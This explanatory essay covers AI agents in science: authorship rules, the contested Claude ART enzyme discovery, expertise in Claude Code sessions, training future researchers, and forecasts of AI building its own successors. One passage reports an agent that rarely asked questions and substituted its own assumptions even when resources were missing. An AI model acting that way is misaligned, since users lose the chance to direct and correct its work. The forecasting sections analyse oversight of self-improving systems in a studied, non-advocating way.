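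Published papers already show that people can take responsibility for work without fully checking it. *Position* (Emami, Willard et al., 2026), a paper on how scientists and agents work together, cites a review that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Each of those papers had authors who were responsible for it, but apparently none of them had looked up every reference.

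A supervisor can't rely on agents to ask for help either. Emami and colleagues gave an agent running GPT-5-mini, a small model, ten research tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. Even when encouraged to use the tool, the agent asked only one question across the ten tasks. It made its own assumptions instead, including when important resources were unavailable. When its instructions required a question before every action, it asked 92 questions and its score fell from 0.36 to 0.24. The only answer it got was an automatic message to continue, so the experiment doesn't show whether good answers would have helped. Stronger models may also be better at knowing when to ask.

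However, a laboratory could take responsibility for an automated researcher without approving every step if it knew how often the system made serious errors and could compensate the people harmed. Similarly, a car manufacturer answers for its brakes although its managers don't inspect each one. This approach would work for frequent, minor errors but not for an accident with a dangerous virus, because the laboratory has no long record of such accidents from which to estimate the risk, and money can't undo the harm.

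Someone should therefore approve such an experiment in advance. That person must understand the plan well enough to question it and be free to refuse. A laboratory could test this by occasionally submitting a seriously flawed plan and seeing whether the approver stops it.

### Who can sign a paper

Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, adopted this rule in 2023, reasoning that a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors have to disclose their use of AI and answer for anything it wrote. *Nature* and *Science* also ruled out AI authors in 2023.

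Funders have focused more on grant applications. In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health announced that it would not consider applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year. Policies change often and differ in what researchers must disclose, so authors should check the current version before submitting.

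The rules are based on the assumption, which Al-Hashimi and Jennings share, that contribution and responsibility belong together. Agents can separate the two, because an agent may choose the question, run the study and write the paper, while the person who signs it contributes only a sentence about the area. The rules make that person responsible for mistakes but don't specify how much credit they deserve.

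The person who signs a paper may also be responsible for faults that are hard to see. Emami and colleagues cite a review in which experts found noticeable plagiarism in 36% of AI-generated papers. An author who has never read the original work has no reason to recognise the copied idea.

A short statement of who did what would help readers know which parts of the work a person had examined and whom to ask about them. For the arithmetic project, it might state that a researcher chose the question, an agent designed and ran the experiments, and a second researcher reran the main one.

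### Who found the enzymes?

Even a detailed statement of contributions may not settle who deserves credit if an agent could have learned from someone else's work. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the company's biologists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They also supplied five known examples.

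About 950 agents searched genetic databases for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most interesting. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme and filed a report for people to review. Anthropic's scientists then analysed and tested the finding. They named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs, and wrote that Claude had taken "the first steps of a biological discovery on its own".

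Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives his account. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing that includes them lists him as a co-inventor. His team had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared with Claude a draft of his dissertation and unpublished details of the enzymes.

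Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the ART system. It also said it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his team had found that pattern more than a year earlier.

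Mestre accepts that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He told CNN he now thinks it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested.

Both sides could be right, since Mestre may have found the system first and the agents may have found it again without his help. The evidence that he knew about it earlier is fairly strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures that documented his research, and the bioengineer Seth Shipman said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years.

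Outsiders would find it much harder to establish whether the agents worked independently, because they can't inspect Claude's training data or Anthropic's access records. The model could also have learned about the enzymes from a legitimate public source, such as the patent filing, if it had been published by then.

The scientists' contribution is uncertain too, because Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and experts in the field. Such a team can put a lot of knowledge into a short instruction. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still sees a real change, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting in the data. Nobody has yet shown what the ART system does or whether it can edit genes.

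Mestre is winding down his projects with Claude because of the dispute, and Finkelstein expects many researchers to hesitate before giving unpublished results to such tools. A research team can protect its claim by posting a dated manuscript before it uses an outside model. AI companies could make their own claims easier to check by publishing the prompts and full search logs with each discovery.

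### What expertise is still worth

Finkelstein describes agents as very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". The largest study of how much the expert matters is about coding: Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

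Claude rated how much each person knew about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by telling Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must enforce. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged that the person had reached the goal and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
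|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28 to 33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91 to 92% |
| Gave up without any code, in sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5 to 7% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to provide most of the benefit. Programming experience mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for everyone else. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice.

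The study compared sessions of similar type and value, but it can't prove that expertise caused the difference. Claude rated both the person's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the person corrected Claude or Claude corrected the person, so a session that went well could have made its user look more knowledgeable.

Research may also require deeper knowledge than these tasks do. In the shadow evaluations, it took specialists who had spent months on the question to explain why the agents' papers were inadequate. Someone with a working knowledge of the field might have accepted them.

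Even if expertise remains valuable, experts may not keep their jobs. The Transmitter's essay compares scientists with textile workers in the Industrial Revolution. Machines took over spinning from the 1760s, and the cheap yarn created a boom for hand-loom weavers that lasted until power looms arrived in the early 1800s. The essay suggests that pure mathematicians may soon be in the spinners' position, while experimental biologists could have a boom like the weavers'.

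The comparison fits Gans and Goldfarb's model, in which a step done by humans gains value until a machine can do it too. It doesn't show how long the boom would last for biologists, and the essay's own range is 30 weeks to 30 years.

### Colleagues and topics

Agents also change how scientists work with each other. The Anthropic employee who misses the small favours between colleagues writes that each one created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness". Claude answers faster and the scientist owes nothing in return, but a colleague who heard the same question might have mentioned that another team is stuck on the same problem.

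Anthropic selected these remarks from internal discussions, so we can't tell from them how many employees feel this way or whether the research has suffered. We have some reason to think it could. Emami and colleagues cite an older analysis in which team papers were 6.3 times more likely to be highly cited than single-author papers. But teams may also attract better-funded projects, and we don't know whether one scientist with 20 agents would do as well as a team.

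If scientists consult the same few models instead of each other, they may also end up studying the same things. Emami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues in which research that used AI produced three times as many papers but covered a 5% less diverse range of topics. For example, a field that went from 1,000 papers on 100 topics to 3,000 papers on 95 would lose only five topics, but the average number of papers per topic would rise from 10 to about 32.

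This doesn't prove that AI caused the narrowing. AI works best where there is a lot of data, so the scientists who use it may gather in those areas. Agents that choose their own experiments might add to the narrowing, since different models often propose the same ones.

Agents could also widen the range of topics scientists study. DANDI, a public archive for neuroscience, contains more than 1,000 datasets, but scientists have used them relatively little because each takes a lot of effort to understand. If agents did that work, a small team could study questions that need a hundred datasets at once. Whether this happens probably depends on what funders and journals reward.

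### How beginners would learn to judge research

Scientists usually learn judgement by doing the work that agents now do. A doctoral student who spends a week looking for the cause of a strange result learns how experiments go wrong. The first open question listed in *The Industrialization of Research*, from LaBRI, a computer science laboratory in Bordeaux, is who trains the next generation when AI does the science.

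Emami and colleagues describe a case that shows why this is a concern. A theorist used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to write up a mathematical result. Over eight exchanges, the model planned the paper, drafted it and expanded the proofs. The theorist pointed out earlier work that the draft had missed and corrected a false assumption in one step. Emami and colleagues compare this to an expert working with a junior collaborator, and think that without the expert the paper would probably have failed or misled its readers. A student in the model's place would have learned from those corrections.

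There is some direct evidence that AI can hinder learning. Emami and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which dependence on AI coding assistants reduced people's conceptual understanding. They also cite research suggesting that younger users are more likely to let AI do their thinking. These findings don't show what happens over a whole career, so the prediction that science will run short of people with good judgement is still conjecture.

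The opposite prediction is also plausible. A student who uses agents might complete 20 small studies during a doctorate instead of four, each time choosing a question and finding out whether it was a good one. That student might become better at choosing questions but worse at working out why an instrument gave a strange reading.

Laboratories have a financial reason to train fewer people whichever prediction is right. Suppose an analysis takes a student 40 hours and a supervisor five hours of guidance. If an agent needs only two hours of the supervisor's time, the agent is better for that project. Training the student is also valuable, but much of the benefit goes to later employers. Funders that care about the whole field therefore have more reason to pay for training than any single laboratory does.

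A shortage would also take years to appear. A field with 1,000 senior scientists who each work for 25 years needs 40 new ones a year to stay the same size. If training takes ten years and the number of students halves today, the number of senior scientists will hold steady for a decade. It will then fall by 20 a year, and training more will take another ten years.

Laboratories and universities could respond in several ways:

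| Remedy | What beginners practise | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Do the first few projects without agents | Every step, including finding their own mistakes | They finish less than people who use agents |
| Write down a prediction or diagnosis before seeing the agent's | Interpreting results | Busy people will be tempted to skip it |
| Review agents' work with planted errors | Recognising faults | Someone has to invent realistic errors |
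| Run many small projects with agents | Choosing questions and dropping weak ones | They may never learn why a method fails |
| Defend each major decision to a supervisor | Explaining their reasons | It takes up the supervisor's time |

The last remedy is close to what Al-Hashimi and Jennings recommend. They expect doctoral supervision to become a partnership between student, supervisor and model, in which the model provides knowledge and computation and the supervisor makes sure the student develops intellectually. They think this makes good supervision more important, so a supervisor can't use all the time that agents save to take on more projects.

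These remedies could work well together. A student might do two projects by hand, then use agents but write down a diagnosis before reading the agents' own. Writing the diagnosis first takes only a few minutes and keeps most of the agents' speed, so it is probably the easiest habit for a laboratory to adopt. But a student who has never run an experiment may have little to base a diagnosis on, so some work by hand should come first.

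A university could test this by randomly assigning new students to different kinds of training. A year later, it could give them all the same flawed study, without agents, and count the flaws they find. It should also test them with agents, since that is how they will probably work. Meanwhile, cutting student numbers is a risky way to save money. If AI learns to judge research, the field will have paid for some training it didn't need, but if it doesn't, the field will have to wait ten years for the people it failed to train.

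## Judging forecasts of fully automated research

The number of students a field should train depends partly on when AI systems can do research alone. Published forecasts range from 2028 to the middle of the century. The forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve, and they are also predicting different things.

### What each forecast predicts

Two of the dates in the table below are OpenAI's goals. The date for months-long projects comes from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a paper by 22 researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close*. In May, Clark (2026) had already given his own forecast in *Automating AI Research*. The Forecasting Research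 Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, published its panel's answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| What the system would do | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Complete research tasks that people assign | OpenAI: reached in September 2026, by its own measurements |
| Run larger projects, with people still free to supervise | OpenAI: target of March 2028 |
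| Carry out research projects that take months | Hinton and others: possibly by mid-2028 |
| Build its own successor with no human involvement | Clark: at least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Outperform about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute's experts: about 40% by 2050 |

OpenAI gave no probability of reaching its target, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned when he announced it that the company might "totally fail." The mid-2028 date is also tentative, because it comes from extending recent trends to projects much longer than any that agents have reliably completed.

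Clark's forecast is about what a system could plausibly do, not what a company will let it do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), makes the same distinction. It defines AI research as automatable when AI can improve AI technology at least as well as human researchers can, at the same cost. Companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Clark could therefore be right even if Anthropic's researchers still approved every new model in 2029.

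The institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Their median date, assuming this happens, is 2050, so the table's 40% is half of that 80%. Their definition is demanding, since a single occupation in which AI falls short would delay the date. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert is underestimating progress.

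To agree with both Clark and the panel, someone would have to believe that a system able to build its own successor might still be decades away from outperforming most lawyers and accountants. This is plausible if each successor takes longer to build than the last, but much less plausible if progress keeps speeding up. So the forecasters probably disagree about what happens after AI starts doing its own research, as well as about definitions.

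### A small model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, and their capability depends on how much research they have done so far:

capability = (total research effort)^r

Suppose also that a system twice as capable does twice as much research per month. Doubling capability requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The systems supply that effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

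If the first doubling takes a year, the next five take this many months:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 |

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The top row is a counterexample in which AI does all the research but progress slows, because the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the systems' ability to find them.

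In the bottom row, progress keeps speeding up without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. All the doublings together take about 41 months, however many there are, so capability becomes infinite on a particular date. The economists use "intelligence explosion" only for this mathematical case. Hinton and his co-authors use the term more loosely, for years of progress compressed into months or less.

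Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must leave something out. One omission is the time it takes to build each new system. At r = 2 the sixth doubling takes 2.1 months, but training a leading model can take more than three, according to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a news report on the paper by Hinton and others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth can't become infinite unless the time per loop falls rapidly towards zero. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Even if no doubling could take less than three months, progress could still be fast, with capability growing up to 16-fold in a year.

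The model also leaves out computing power and data, assumes that r never changes, and applies only once AI does all the research. Until then, the steps that still need people limit how much a more capable system can add, as Amdahl's law predicts.

### A year's progress in five weeks

Hinton and his co-authors calculate how fast progress could become if research were fully automated. 董 reports that they use estimates of r from the history of three areas of AI research, with central values of about 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at similar values, progress could be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

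Even within that range, the value of r makes a large difference. In the small model, progress becomes ten times as fast after about seven doublings if r is 1.9, but only after about 20 if r is 1.2.

The paper's main reason for expecting so much research effort is that a company can copy its AI researchers. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. If AI matched the best of them and cost about as much to run as current models, a leading company's existing computers could support the equivalent of millions of researchers. But they would still share the same chips for their experiments. According to the paper, high-quality data from natural sources also probably won't meet training needs after 2028, and nobody yet knows how well synthetic data can replace it.

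Olson (2026) writes in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that the authors call the explosion far from certain. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos* adds that they describe their evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. The estimates of r, for example, come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many improvements to training methods help mainly in larger models. If so, the same amount of research would achieve less in a company that couldn't expand its computing power.

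### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues examine a loop in which people still do part of the work. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score.

They assume that tripling research effort makes training three times as efficient, which corresponds to an r of 1. From past models, they estimate that this would add about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

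The best available estimate is lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the 2026 survey described earlier, Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had quadrupled their output, which works out to about 9% for each of the 16 points. At 15% per point, their output would have risen more than ninefold.

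The true figure could be well below 9%. In August, Anthropic didn't believe that its research as a whole was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Even if research speed had doubled over 16 points, the increase would be only 4.4% per point.

But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first ten points raised output by 25% and the last six multiplied it by 3.2. Output would still have grown fourfold, but each of the last six points would have added 21%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

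The threshold also depends on r. In the same calculation, the estimates that Hinton and his co-authors use lower the threshold to about 13% (r = 1.2) or about 8% (r = 1.9). With an r of 1.9, a gain of 9% per point would be enough.

Naam is more sceptical. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the 9% figure would have to rise only about 1.7-fold. He still expects very fast progress, and admits that he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it.

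In a newer estimate, from 24 October, progress sped up without more people or computers in 49% of simulations (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The model separates two effects of better AI. More capable systems can take over more research tasks, and more efficient ones do more work per unit of computing power on the tasks they already have. Progress speeds up only if both improve fast enough, because neither can make up for the other. Capability probably improves fast enough, while efficiency is close to the borderline. The 49% is the share of plausible assumptions that lead to an acceleration, so it doesn't indicate when one might begin.

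Efficiency was also the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast training efficiency grows for the most advanced models, and these range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. AI companies could narrow that range with data they already have. Until they do, the evidence suggests that the loop was probably too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, but the margin is too narrow to support a confident forecast for 2028.

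Even a real acceleration might be brief or narrow. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, agents can at most double its speed. Agents might also get much better at improving training code while improving little at work that is harder to score, such as running a business. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

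In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures:

| Scenario | What people do in AI research | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls, but today's models spread through the economy | Everything that today's agents can't | Unlikely |
| AI does most of the development, and the gains compound | Set directions and judge results | Where the company is probably heading |
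| AI systems build their own successors | Oversee and verify the work | Plausible, with effects it can't predict |

Progress could stall if good judgement doesn't come from larger models and more data, if companies run short of chips and electricity, or if the public opposes it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic still expects large changes in this scenario, with a company of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. In the second scenario, such a company could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

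In the third scenario, the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would set the pace. That pace could still slow, as it does in the small model when r is 0.5. Anthropic is least certain whether such systems would remain safe. Rare faults in today's models could become more common as each model builds the next, or the models might find solutions that people haven't found.

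### Does incremental progress need new ideas?

Anthropic argues that research taste may matter less than people think because most progress is incremental. One objection is that rare major ideas, such as the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), determine what the incremental work can achieve.

Suppose each major idea allows a tenfold improvement before researchers exhaust it, and a new idea arrives every five years. If people need the full five years to exploit each idea, AI improves 10,000-fold in 20 years. If agents need only one year, each improvement arrives sooner, but the total after 20 years is the same because the agents spend four of every five years waiting for the next idea.

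If there is a backlog of ideas, however, agents could speed up progress for a long time. For example, if people needed 20 years to exploit each idea, new ideas would arrive long before they had finished with the old ones.

The history of AI gives some support to the idea of a backlog. Cunningham and colleagues note that by 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so that one major idea has supported at least seven years of improvement, although smaller ideas contributed too.

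Agents may run out of improvements they can find while people can still find more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, it will work quickly at first and then stop once it has picked those apples. Adding more robots of the same height won't help, because they can't reach the remaining apples.

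The NanoGPT speedrun is a good test because people have already found most of the easy improvements. It is also incremental work with an exact score, where Anthropic's argument should be strongest. METR gave six models a version from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000. By METR's rough estimate of what human work costs, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%. The Decoder reports that AI agents have made only small contributions so far.

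Agents could also help produce major ideas. If they run thousands of experiments, some results will be strange, and one might lead to a better design than the transformer. Someone would have to recognise that result's importance, and today's agents often abandon or misread unexpected results. Anthropic's argument is therefore a good reason to expect faster progress over the next few years, but a weaker reason to expect that progress to keep accelerating without people.

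### Why other fields may take longer

A forecast for AI research may be wrong for biology, medicine or social science, even though Anthropic expects many of the same skills to transfer. One reason is that only advances in AI make automated researchers more capable. An agent that finds a better cancer drug helps patients, but the agent that looks for the next drug is no more capable than before.

Results also take longer in other fields. AI researchers can often measure a result within hours, while a study of ageing in mice can take years. AI systems might therefore be able to automate research on some biological questions much earlier than on others.

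Anthropic points out that learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the researcher is. AI could still help by choosing better drugs to test. Suppose a company runs ten trials of six years each, and one drug succeeds. If AI tripled the success rate, the company would have three new drugs instead of one, but each would still take six years to test. Patients would benefit a lot, but a year of medical progress would not shrink to five weeks.

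Social scientists often can't run the experiment they need. An economist studying how a pension reform affects people in old age has to wait for them to grow old, and can't repeat the reform under different conditions. Agents could search decades of records for similar reforms, which might answer many neglected questions quickly. But those reforms took place in other countries or periods, so someone has to judge whether the comparison is fair. People may also change their behaviour when they hear about the findings.

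Mathematics could be automated earlier than AI research, because computers can check formal proofs and the work needs no experiments. Forecasters still have to specify whether they mean proving theorems or deciding which ones are worth proving.

### What should change an estimate

According to CSET, some observers see today's use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. New evidence helps us judge between these views if we would expect it under one but not the other.

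Suppose a reader puts the chance of an automated researcher by the end of 2028 at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. If an observation is three times as likely when such a system is coming as when it isn't, the odds become 9 to 7, and the estimate rises to 56%. If a company would have made the same announcement either way, the estimate should stay at 30%.

| What to watch | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
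|---|---|---|
| Open-ended projects | Specialists accept agents' papers in shadow evaluations that report every run | Newer models make the same mistakes with larger budgets |
| Long tasks inside AI companies | People step in less often as the tasks get longer | Agents still need as much correction as before |
| The value of a better model | Teams that get it at random do at least 15% more research per index point | The gain stays well below 10% |
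| The pace of AI progress | It rises while staff and computing power stay level | It rises only when companies buy more computers |
| Highly optimised programs | Agents keep finding improvements | Their gains stop after the easy ones |
| Major ideas | Other laboratories adopt a method that an agent proposed and recognised as important | Such methods still come from people |

Together, these observations would be more convincing than any one of them, provided they don't all come from the same company's records. A rise in the share of code that AI writes should now change an estimate very little, because that share is already high and people still choose the direction of the research.

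Spending on agents is also weak evidence. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. That growth reflects how much the company expects from its agents, but doesn't measure how much research they produce. The economists would like companies to publish how fast their training methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

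For forecasts about medical research, different evidence deserves more weight, such as whether drugs chosen by AI succeed more often in large trials. An AI system could build its own successor before the first of those trials finishes.
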